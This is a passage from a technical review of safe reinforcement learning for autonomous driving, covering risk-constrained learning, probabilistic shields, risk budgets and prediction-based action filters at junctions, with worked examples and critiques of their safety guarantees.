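When value and risk have the same discount factor, maximising the weighted sum is equivalent to adding a crash penalty of 1/ξ to the reward. The switch at the junction corresponds to a penalty of about 1,590. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore still use a penalty, but the designer chooses a tolerable risk and the algorithm finds the penalty, starting with a very large one and lowering it while measuring the probability of failure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes the opposite need. The penalty would generally have to rise during training, because one lenient enough to get a poor driver moving becomes too lenient as the driver improves.

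### The grid world

The grid is six by six, and the 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the corner next to both lines of error states, and the other is in the opposite corner, far from them. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the other three directions. It receives 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Geibel and Wysotzki set ω at 0.13 and counted a state as unsafe if its risk was higher.

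| Policy | Mean value | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk (ξ = 0) | 0.442 | 11 |
| Result of the algorithm (ξ = 0.64) | not reported | 11 |
| Maximum value | 0.46 | 13 |

Under the minimum-risk policy, the only unsafe states are the 11 error cells. To keep the risk of every other cell below the threshold, the policy sends the agent to the distant goal even from some cells close to the near one. The maximum-value policy makes two more cells unsafe. Both are three steps from the near goal, and from each the agent moves along the edge, where a single slip can end the episode.

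At ξ = 0.64, the agent turns away from the edge in these two cells but still takes the short route from cells two steps from the goal. Any further increase in ξ would have raised the risk in at least one cell above the threshold.

The minimum-risk policy gave up only about 4 per cent of the value here. One reason is that reaching a goal put the agent permanently out of danger, so even an agent that ignored reward tried to finish the task. In driving, by contrast, a policy that minimises only risk can keep the car parked.

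### The feed tank

In the second experiment, a tank collects two fluctuating streams and feeds a distillation column, which works best at an inflow of 0.8. At each of 16 time steps, the agent chooses the tank's outflow from 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05, and loses reward equal to the squared difference from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and any level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 is an error state.

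This task shows why a steady return does not imply a low risk. Some earlier methods measured risk by how much the return varies, or by its worst outcome. Suppose the agent always chooses 0.8. It loses nothing at any step, so its return is zero in every run, which is the best possible score, with no variance. But the inflow averages 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5 in the first four steps, and each unit of inflow above 0.8 raises the level by 0.1. After four steps, the average level is 0.74, just below the limit of 0.75. Given the spread and correlation of the inflows, the level is above the limit at that point in about 30 per cent of runs.

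Geibel and Wysotzki tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch that has an adjustable level of caution based on worst-case returns. It learned the constant outflow of 0.8, and changing the level of caution made no useful difference. With a crash penalty, the return would have reflected the overflow, but the designer would again have had to guess the size of the penalty.

They compared their own method with a mostly analytical one by Li and colleagues, which requires a linear system and normally distributed inflows. One version of their agent observed the tank level (closed loop). The other knew only the time and its own past actions (open loop). The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

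| Method | 20% permitted risk | 10% permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed loop | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, open loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

Halving the permitted risk made the closed-loop agent's deviation 2.6 times as large. That agent's learned policies met the constraint in every test run, while the open-loop agent's met it in 99 per cent of runs on average. Comparing the closed-loop agent with Li and colleagues' method is partly unfair, because their method fixes all 16 outflows in advance, as the open-loop agent does. The open-loop agent performed better than their method at the laxer threshold and worse at the stricter one.

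In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk the agent reached was 6.2 per cent, so it could not have met a threshold of 5 per cent. Geibel and Wysotzki expected more information, such as the inflow rates, to lower this minimum. The risk an agent can achieve depends on what it observes. For example, a car that cannot measure an oncoming vehicle's speed has to treat fast and slow vehicles alike.

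The thresholds apply to estimated risks, and with neural networks the method offers no guarantee in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki checked each learned policy in 1,000 test runs, which is enough to measure a 10 per cent risk to within about two percentage points. Collisions in ordinary driving are much rarer, so a similar check would need far more runs.

### The agent learns about risk by failing

The algorithm constrains risk in the final policy but not during exploration. Even at ξ = 0, the agent has to enter error states to learn where they are. Geibel and Wysotzki do not report how often this happened during training.

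García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, did count failures when they tested the method on other tasks, after adapting it to continuous actions and giving it a safe starting policy. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent with ξ = 0 took about 6,000 of 12,000 episodes to learn the risk function. It then failed less often but balanced the pole poorly. In a simulated parking task, the agent with ξ = 1 earned more reward than with lower values of ξ but kept crashing into the wall.

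Their own method can identify dangerous states without any crashes. It first records the states that a safe, programmed driver passes through. A state has a risk of 0 if it is close to a recorded one and 1 if it is not. Where the risk is 1, the programmed driver takes over as a fallback policy. In the other states, the agent tries small random variations of the recorded actions, and the designer gradually increases the size of these variations.

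With small variations, the car had no collisions in 500 parking attempts but parked only slightly better than the programmed driver. With variations 100 times as large, it earned the most reward but collided 78.8 times on average. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the steering, the car crashed repeatedly even without exploration. Unfamiliarity is also a crude measure of danger, because many states the programmed driver never visited are harmless.

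### When one policy cannot suit every state

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same state, is best for all starting states. With a risk limit, there may be no such policy. Suppose a bold policy has a value of 10 and a risk of 2 per cent, a cautious one has a value of 2 and no risk, and the limit is 1 per cent. The best deterministic choice is the cautious policy. Choosing between the two by coin toss at the start of each episode gives a value of 6 and a risk of 1 per cent. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm considers only deterministic policies, so it cannot find this solution.

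Discounting reward and risk differently creates another conflict. In the grid world, rewards had a discount factor of 0.9, but risk had a factor of 1, because discounting it would have changed its meaning as a probability. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.2 to the weighted value and 0.1 to the risk. An agent starting at the shortcut should take it. For an agent that starts 20 steps earlier, the same reward is worth 0.2 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.024, while the added risk is still 0.1. That agent should plan to skip the shortcut, so no fixed rule for that state is right for both agents.

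Learning can therefore go back and forth between policies without settling. For a fixed ξ and a finite number of states, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence if the two factors are equal and below 1. If both equal 1, as in the tank, the guarantee also requires conditions such as every episode ending eventually. Their grid world met neither set of conditions, but the learning rate shrank towards zero and the policy settled anyway. In other preliminary trials, they saw oscillation, mostly between sensible policies.

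Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, had already proved that an optimal solution to such problems can choose some actions at random at first and then follow a fixed deterministic rule from some step onward. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, gave both criteria the same discount factor because problems with unequal ones are rare and very hard to solve. He ran a weighted method on 20 randomly generated problems, and it did about as well as linear programming, which can find randomised policies but needs a full model of the environment. The policies found by linear programming were rarely randomised, so restricting the search to deterministic policies barely reduced performance.

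That need not hold for a particular task. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the trained agent is in use.

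### How discounting hides distant danger

The simplest way to restore convergence is to discount risk as well, so that a crash i steps away counts as γ^i instead of 1. With a factor of 0.9, an unavoidable crash 20 steps away counts as about 0.12. This is below the grid world's threshold of 0.13, so the state would be classified as safe. For a car that makes a decision every half second, 20 steps is ten seconds.

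| Discount factor | Certain crash in 5 steps | In 20 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) proves that a discounted risk estimate combines how likely the first violation is with how soon it comes, so a low value may only mean that the violation is far off. An estimate of 0.12, for example, could mean either a 12 per cent chance of crashing immediately or a higher chance of crashing later.

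Geibel and Wysotzki point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so the discounted risk is still a probability, but of failing before the episode ends in this way. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses the same interpretation for the probability of staying safe. With a discount factor of 0.9 and half-second steps, the agent evaluates its risk as though its drive will last only about five more seconds on average.

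For a task without a natural end, however, undiscounted risk is useless for comparing drivers. A driver with a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step will eventually crash, and so will one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so both have a risk of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, their risks are about 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which at least ranks them correctly.

Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning the policy with an estimate of the discounted risk and using a separate estimate of the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. In the grid world, this produced the same policy as before. Simsir and colleagues similarly use the discounted value to penalise actions that lead towards a violation, and adjust the strength of the penalty according to the undiscounted cost of recent episodes.

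Discounting can also make an agent's estimate of its chance of success too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. Discounting gives a distant goal less weight, so a safe but long route looks worse than it is. The paper adds a correction factor that brings the estimates much closer to the true probabilities.

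## A minimum probability of safety: a left turn with risk computed in advance

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent had to enter error states to learn where they were. A designer with a model of how traffic moves can calculate the risks before training and block dangerous actions from the first episode. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, did this for a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. Their agent had no collisions in 10,000 runs of each of three tasks, while an unrestricted agent collided in up to 1 per cent of runs.

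### From a specification to a set of permitted actions

The designer first writes down what the car must do in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Bouton and colleagues' specification is

$$\neg\,\text{collision}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{goal}$$

with a threshold of 0.9999. The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The car must avoid collisions until it reaches the goal, a point 20 metres from the junction, and it must get there eventually. The threshold allows about one failure in 10,000.

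A **probabilistic model checker** is a program that takes a complete model of a system, including the probability of every transition, and calculates how likely a specification is to hold. This one uses value iteration. It starts by giving goal states a probability of 1 and all other states 0. It then repeats the following update for every state s and action a:

$$P_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P_k(s',a')$$

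The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. The first pass finds the states one step from the goal, the second finds those two steps away, and so on until the numbers stop changing. Collision states stay at 0 because the episode ends there. The result, Pr^max(s, a), is the probability that the car succeeds if it takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible.

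Suppose a car at the stop line decides to go. With probability 0.95, it finds the junction clear and is certain to succeed. With probability 0.05, the oncoming car speeds up and the position becomes tight. From there, braking hard succeeds with probability 0.999 and driving on with probability 0.95. The calculation uses the higher probability, so the chance of success from the stop line is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.99995. If the car drove on in the tight position, that chance would be 0.9975.

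The permitted set contains every action whose value is above the threshold λ:

$$\text{Act}(s)=\{a\mid \Pr{}^{\max}(s,a)>\lambda\}$$

With λ = 0.9999, the car at the stop line may go. In the tight position, neither braking nor driving on meets this threshold, so Act(s) is empty. The agent then follows a fallback policy, which ignores the reward and takes the action with the highest probability of success, in this case braking.

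When the set of permitted actions is not empty, the agent chooses only from that set, using epsilon-greedy exploration. This restriction remains after training. Unlike the Munich group's worst-case sets, this check weights each manoeuvre another driver might make by its probability.

### The simulated junction

The agent chooses among four accelerations along a fixed path: −4, −2, 0 and 2 metres per second squared. In the three tasks, it has to avoid one pedestrian, one car, or both.

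The other car follows simple rules. It yields to a crossing pedestrian, gives way when turning left and keeps its distance from vehicles ahead. The simulator adds −1, 0 or 1 metre per second squared to its acceleration at random. The pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, with a random variation of the same size. If the other car or the pedestrian is absent, it appears at the next step with probability 0.7. The agent knows the route the other car will take.

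Value iteration needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 metres, vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second and walking speeds into steps of 1 metre per second. This gives 204 states for the agent's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. A model with all three would have 204 × 793 × 145 states, or about 23 million, so they solved the car and pedestrian problems separately and permitted only actions that both solutions allowed. If there were none, the car braked hard.

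The real positions fall between grid points, so the program interpolates between the nearest ones. This introduces an error, which a designer can allow for by setting a stricter threshold.

Both the restricted and the unrestricted agent trained for one million steps using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. Bouton and colleagues compared them with a hand-written set of rules and with a driver that picks permitted actions at random. The table shows collision rates, with the average number of time steps to the goal in brackets.

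| Driver | Pedestrian | Car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice within Act(s) | 0% (77.06) | 0% (76.28) | 0% (87.30) |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% (41.83) | 2.18% (26.62) | 3.62% (42.05) |
| Unrestricted learning | 0.63% (22.71) | 0.2% (14.8) | 0.96% (22.16) |
| Learning within Act(s) | 0% (17.24) | 0% (22.44) | 0% (28.47) |

### Why one task became faster and two became slower

The restriction cut the crossing time by 24 per cent in the task with a pedestrian, but raised it by 52 per cent in the task with a car and by 28 per cent in the task with both. Bouton and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the collision rates suggest some reasons.

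With a pedestrian, the unrestricted agent was both slower and more dangerous than the restricted one, so it was not trading safety for speed. It had failed to find a policy that was better on both counts. It had to learn from a single reward both when to stop for a pedestrian and how to cross quickly. The restricted agent only had to learn how to cross quickly, because the filter already ruled out the dangerous actions.

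With a car, the unrestricted agent did gain time by taking risks. It crossed in 14.8 steps and collided in 20 of 10,000 runs, which is 20 times the rate the specification allows. An agent that has to pass up the riskier gaps waits longer. In the task with both a car and a pedestrian, some of the delay probably comes from combining a separate calculation for each. The car yields to pedestrians, which gives the agent a chance to turn, but the calculation for the car leaves out the pedestrian.

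Changing the reward did not achieve the same result. Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties from 1 to 5, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With a penalty of 5, the unrestricted agent did not move. The safest policy that crossed at least as fast as the random driver was trained with a penalty of 1.5. They also varied the penalty for each time step, and the restricted agent reached combinations of speed and safety that the unrestricted one never did.

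The random driver had learned nothing and still had no collisions, so the filter alone was enough to keep the car safe, and an agent should be safe even at the start of training. Learning then reduced the crossing time in the pedestrian task from 77 steps to 17. However, the random driver is a mild test of the filter. The four accelerations average −1 metre per second squared, so a car that picks freely among them spends much of its time slow or stationary. A reward for speed will push an agent towards the riskiest actions that the filter allows.

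The training curve for the task with both road users partly addresses this concern. The restricted agent did not collide during training and collected as much reward as the unrestricted one, so the restriction did not stop it from learning to cross. But the reward in this comparison was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, with no penalty for time, so the curve gives little information about how quickly the agent crossed.

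### What 10,000 runs without a collision can prove

If the true collision rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no collisions in 10,000 runs would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Even a policy at the limit, or somewhat above it, is therefore quite likely to have no collisions. With 95 per cent confidence, the result shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Confirming the limit at that confidence would take about 30,000 runs of the same task without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions may occur in more simulations, but believe the threshold is strict enough to prevent them in this simulator.

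The simulator also uses the same traffic model as the risk calculation, apart from the grid, so more runs would reveal errors from the grid but not from the model. If real drivers sometimes fail to yield to pedestrians, both the calculated risks and the risks measured in the tests will be too low. Bouton and colleagues say the model has to be conservative for the result to hold in the real world.

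*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) requires knowing only which transitions are possible, and estimates their probabilities during training. The shield, as filters on actions are usually called in this literature, then works with a range for each risk. If the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield can become less strict as data accumulate, but if it starts out too strict, the agent may never collect the data needed to relax it.

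### Risk that accumulates over a turn

Even with a perfect model, the threshold applies to each decision and not to the whole turn. Pr^max is calculated as if the car will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but the agent may again choose something riskier at the next step.

Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and at every step the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a risk of immediate collision just under 1 per cent. The risky action passes the check each time. An agent that takes it 28 times, roughly the number of steps in a turn in the task with both road users, succeeds with a probability of about 0.99²⁸, or 75 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9999, the probability rises to 99.7 per cent, but the collision risk of 0.28 per cent is still 28 times what the specification appears to allow.

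In the task with one car, where a turn took about 22 steps, the same reasoning gives a worst-case collision rate of 0.22 per cent. The unrestricted agent collided in 0.2 per cent of runs. The filter therefore does not guarantee that the restricted agent is safer than the unrestricted one. The evidence that it is safer comes from the tests.

The same gap affects the requirement to reach the goal. Waiting passes the check as long as the car could still cross safely later, so an agent could wait forever without taking a forbidden action. The agent crosses because it is rewarded for reaching the goal.

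*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on total risk. In one example, an agent meets three hazards, each with a 10 per cent risk of failure, and can avoid the first two but not the third. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and a filter like Act(s) checks each decision. Accepting the first hazard and avoiding the second gives a total risk of 19 per cent, so the filter allows it. If the agent survives, its risk from accepting the second hazard is again 19 per cent, so the filter allows that too. An agent that accepts both and then faces the third fails 27.1 per cent of the time.

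Brorholt and colleagues' shield also has this weakness. They chose to ignore the risk already taken because tracking it would make the calculation much harder.

A shield with memory cannot solve the problem completely either. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, and in each it can choose between a safe action and certain failure. With a limit of 50 per cent, a policy that chooses failure in one place and the safe action in the other is acceptable. Because the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other place, it can leave all such policies unchanged only by allowing the failing action in both. An agent that chooses that action in both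 places then fails every time.

Heck and colleagues respond by giving up some acceptable policies. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent tried to make, if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. They tested it on a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 20 per cent. A common shield without memory, which limits the risk each action may add, blocked nothing, and the drone failed 24 per cent of the time. With the online shield, the drone failed about 16 per cent of the time and could carry out 54 per cent of its choices, compared with 21 per cent under a shield that allowed only the safest actions.

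### Giving the agent a budget of risk

Another solution is to give the agent a risk budget for the episode and track what remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining budget to the state. Suppose a car has a budget of 1 per cent for a turn and takes an action with a 0.4 per cent risk of immediate collision. If it doesn't collide, it has about 0.6 per cent left. The agent also decides how to divide the remainder among the situations that may follow, and may keep more for a busy junction than for an empty one. The average of the amounts assigned to these situations, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no situation may receive less than its lowest achievable risk.

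This limits the risk of the whole episode during training and afterwards, if the designer knows the relevant probabilities. In grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman, the agent stayed within its limit throughout training. In most tasks it learned only slightly more slowly than an unrestricted agent, but it learned much more slowly where the shortest route was dangerous and it had to find a way round.

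*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead sets a separate risk threshold for each step and proves that the whole episode meets its limit if the thresholds sum to no more than that limit. The simplest plan divides the limit equally. For a 28-step turn with a total limit of 0.0001, each action would need a success probability above about 0.9999964. The paper describes equal division as typically too conservative, since many steps involve almost no risk and their share goes unused.

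A running budget wastes less, but the designer has to subtract the right quantity from it. Pr^max includes all future risk, so subtracting the corresponding failure probability at every step counts the same risk repeatedly. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the risk of failing at the current step. When the transition probabilities were known, their method earned more reward than the 2025 method in all four comparison tasks, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. They attribute this to the simpler choices their agent has to make. In one task, their method's measured safety was 95.1 per cent against a requirement of 96, a difference within the statistical error.

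Two other methods use budgets without a known traffic model. *ProSh* (2025) augments each state with the expected discounted cost the agent may still incur. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action and tightens that limit as costs accumulate. Its guarantee depends on accurate cost estimates and an available safe fallback.

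The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* found no earlier use of probabilistic shielding on MDPs for realistic self-driving. The experiments by Heck, Hamel-De le Court, Goodall and their colleagues don't involve road traffic either. A budget would still suit the junction in Bouton and colleagues' work, because a turn has a clear beginning and end.

### More road users, some of them hidden

A grid that includes every car and pedestrian at a busy junction would be far too large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) therefore breaks the scene into smaller ones, each with the agent's car, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle that may block the view. The risks are calculated in advance for the agent, one car and one pedestrian together, using the 23-million-state model that the first study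 avoided. Calculating them together captures interactions such as the other car stopping for the pedestrian.

For a scene with three cars and two pedestrians, the program looks up all six pairs and takes the lowest probability of success for each action:

$$P_S(b,a)=\min_i P_S(b_i,a)$$

Here b is the agent's belief about the whole scene, and b_i is its belief about one small scene. The agent combines the Q-values in the same way, so a distant car with little influence on the turn does not affect the decision.

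Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum could make the car too cautious in crowds. It can also make the car too bold, because the minimum reflects only the most dangerous pair. If five cars each leave a success probability of 0.9999 and the risks are independent, the minimum is still 0.9999, but the probability of avoiding all five is about 0.9995. The risk is then about five times as high as the filter calculates, even before it accumulates over time.

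To account for hidden road users, five recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier observations, estimate where the car and pedestrian are and how likely each is to be present. Bouton and colleagues trained each network on a different part of a set of 3,000 simulated trajectories, so the networks' disagreement indicates how uncertain the agent should be. The longer a stretch of road stays out of sight, the higher the estimated probability that a car is there. The program also adds one absent car and one absent pedestrian to every scene, so the agent always allows for a road user who has not yet appeared.

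The risk calculation assumes that the agent observes the full state. When the agent is uncertain, the program averages over the possible states as if the uncertainty would disappear at the next step. The original guarantee therefore does not cover sensor errors.

The tests covered five situations: noisy sensors, a car hidden behind an obstacle, a car that interacts with a pedestrian, an oncoming driver who yields, and heavy traffic with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians. In the noisy-sensor, hidden-car and heavy-traffic tests, position measurements had a typical error of 0.5 metres, and the sensors missed a visible road user 10 per cent of the time. The restricted agent had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. All the driving policies took similar times in the first four situations. In heavy traffic, the unrestricted agent was about twice as fast as the hand-written rules, and the restricted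 agent was nearly as fast as the unrestricted one.

The number of calculations grows with the number of cars multiplied by the number of pedestrians and obstacles. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, the program was too slow to decide every 0.1 seconds. Bouton and colleagues suggest deciding every 0.5 seconds or running the calculations in parallel.

### A probability bound from sampled runs

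A designer without a traffic model can instead run a trained policy many times and count its failures. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use this approach. A policy is **probably approximately safe** if its probability of breaking a safety rule is at most ε, and the procedure that produced this bound gives a wrong one with probability at most δ. (This ε has nothing to do with epsilon-greedy exploration.)

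In the simplest case, with no failures in N runs and a single adjustable parameter, the theorem that they use requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\delta$$

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the smallest ε is about 0.7 per cent. To show a failure rate of at most 0.01 per cent with the same confidence, a designer would need about 69,000 runs without a failure. The bound applies to whole runs, so it includes risk that accumulates from one decision to the next. It can also cover rules that no single state can break, such as a limit on average speed.

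To find where the policy is safe, Prashant and Easwaran also fit two barrier certificates, one strict and one looser. Each is a function that marks out a region of safe states. They treat states between the two boundaries as tentatively unsafe. A neural network generates examples of such states, and the agent trains further from starting points likely to lead to them.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot and a pole-balancing task, with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001. The bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 11–41 per cent to 9–18 per cent for the robot, and from 21–48 per cent to 10–15 per cent for the pole. With continued ordinary training instead, the bounds were 20–45 per cent for the robot and 21–43 per cent for the pole.

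Even the best upper bound, 15 per cent, is 1,500 times the failure rate that Bouton and colleagues specified for the left turn. The method measures an existing policy, so it does not restrict the agent during learning, and the designer has to sample again whenever further training changes the policy. The bound applies on the road only if the situations there are as varied and as frequent as those in the sampled runs.

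## Predicted collisions as a filter: a T-junction turn tried on a real car

Bouton and colleagues needed a large traffic model to calculate every risk before training began. A filter that needs less computation can estimate the danger while the car is driving, by predicting where nearby vehicles will soon be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) built such a filter at the Honda Research Institute in the US. They used it to train an agent in simulation, then tried the agent on a real car at a T-junction in California.

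### From a prediction to a list of permitted moves

The agent's car is at a junction without traffic lights. It can wait, or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. For each acceleration, the filter works out where the car would be at every moment of the crossing. It also predicts the path of every other vehicle, assuming each keeps its current speed.

Drivers change speed and sensors make errors, so the filter surrounds each predicted position with a region that grows with time. In the experiments, this region allowed a fixed 2 metres for detection errors, plus a margin that grew with the square of the prediction time. The margin was meant to cover six standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical error). If an acceleration would make the agent's car overlap another vehicle's region, the filter removes it from the list. A deep Q-network then chooses one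 of the remaining accelerations or waits.

Suppose a car is approaching at 50 km/h from 65 metres away, and the agent's car must travel 10 metres to clear its lane. Suppose also that the growing part of the margin is half a metre times the square of the time in seconds, which is the distance a driver would gain by accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. At the highest acceleration, the agent's car clears the lane after 3.7 seconds. By then, the other car should have covered 51 metres, and the front of its region is at 59 metres, so the filter allows the move. At 1.0 metre per second squared, the crossing takes 4.5 seconds. The other car should have covered 62 metres by then, still short of 65, but the front of its region is at 74 metres, so the filter blocks this acceleration. It also blocks the lowest one.

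Unlike the Munich group's set-based prediction, the Honda filter leaves out behaviour classed as sufficiently unlikely, so it allows more actions but provides weaker safety guarantees.

### Why a complete check is intractable

An action is safe if some sequence of later actions avoids every collision. With |A| actions and T time steps, there are |A|^T possible sequences. Four actions over 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion. If one other driver also has four options at each step, the number of joint sequences is the square of that.

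Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura avoid this search in two ways. They assume that other vehicles keep a constant speed, with a margin for error, instead of considering every sequence of actions the drivers might choose. They also treat each acceleration as a fixed plan for the whole crossing, so the filter does not have to search through the agent's later choices. It only compares the agent's car with each of the m other vehicles at each of the T steps, which takes mT comparisons per acceleration, or 100 for five vehicles and 20 steps.

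Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura acknowledge that their simplifications weaken the safety guarantee and may produce a suboptimal policy. For example, a car that sets off gently and then speeds up might fit through a gap that none of the three fixed plans can use.

### How much safety a margin buys

They estimate the remaining risk with Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability that a value is at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k², so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

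In their example, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 5 metres. Of this, 4 metres come from what the driver might do and 3 from noise (independent errors combine as squares, and 4² + 3² = 5²). A margin of three standard deviations is therefore 15 metres. The calculation also assumes that the other driver acts to avoid a collision, which adds 8 metres, or twice the 4-metre deviation. Only noise of 23 metres or more would then cause a crash:

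$$k=\frac{3\times5+2\times4}{3}\approx7.7,\qquad P(\text{collision})\le\frac{1}{2k^2}\approx0.9\%$$

For five vehicles, the bounds add up to about 4 per cent.

The factor of 2 in the denominator assumes that the error distribution is symmetric. Chebyshev's inequality covers errors in both directions, but only errors towards the agent's car cause a crash, so the bound can be halved if both directions are equally likely. They may not be. For instance, a tracker that lags behind accelerating vehicles will mostly be wrong in one direction. Without symmetry, the best general bound for one direction is 1/(1 + k²). *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type* (Marshall and Olkin, 1960) describes this bound as already known and extends it to several variables.

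The assumption about the other driver matters more. If that driver moves 8 metres towards the agent's car instead of away from it, the margin shrinks to 7 metres, or about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise. The table shows the bound per vehicle under different assumptions, and the last row gives the exact probability for normally distributed noise.

| Noise | Driver helps (7.7 deviations) | Driver does neither (5) | Driver closes in (2.3) |
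|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.9% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Any distribution | 1.7% | 3.8% | 15.5% |
| Normal | practically 0 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

Even the lowest Chebyshev bound is about 85 times the 0.01 per cent failure rate that Bouton and colleagues specified for their left turn. These bounds are upper limits, so the true risk may be far lower. If the noise were normally distributed, the risk would be negligible unless the other driver closed in. But a designer who doesn't know the distribution can't claim the lower risk.

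Relying on other drivers to cooperate can be dangerous. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated motorway ramp, where the car has to predict whether an approaching vehicle will yield. Three planners that overestimated the other driver's cooperation each collided in 3 to 5 of 20 runs. The paper's own planner used the same safety measure with better predictions and had no collisions.

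### Training to disturb others less or keep further away

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained an earlier Honda agent, which had no safety filter, to cross junctions. It finished faster and reached its goal more often than a commonly used hand-written rule, but an agent that learns to cross quickly may force other drivers to brake.

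Because Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura relied on the filter to avoid collisions, they could use the reward for other objectives. They tried two, making other vehicles brake less and keeping a greater distance from them. They trained the agents in 20,000 simulations and tested them in 1,000 trials.

No collisions were recorded during training. If the runs were independent and equally risky, the collision rate would be below about 0.015 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, far below the theoretical bounds. Such a low rate is plausible because the experiments used a wider margin than the example and simulated drivers may behave more predictably than real ones. The filter also caused more timeouts, in which the car did not cross within the time allowed.

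They also compared the learned policies with a more cautious rule-based agent. A car that waits for an empty road does well on both objectives, because it makes nobody brake and stays far from everyone. A learned policy is only an improvement if it also gets across in a reasonable time, so timeouts matter as much as braking and distance.

### The test in Mountain View

The researchers road-tested the network trained to keep its distance, running it on an autonomous car at a T-junction in Mountain View. They describe how the car behaved but do not report the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a collision rate to compare with the simulation.

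The test shows that the pipeline can work with real sensors and real traffic, which none of the driving experiments in the previous sections tested. Because the network had already learned its policy in simulation, the test does not show that an agent can explore safely on a road. If the network had continued to learn at the junction, the filter would also have had to catch its exploratory mistakes, using a prediction that assumes other drivers keep a constant speed, which they may not do.

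### The cost of masking at busy junctions

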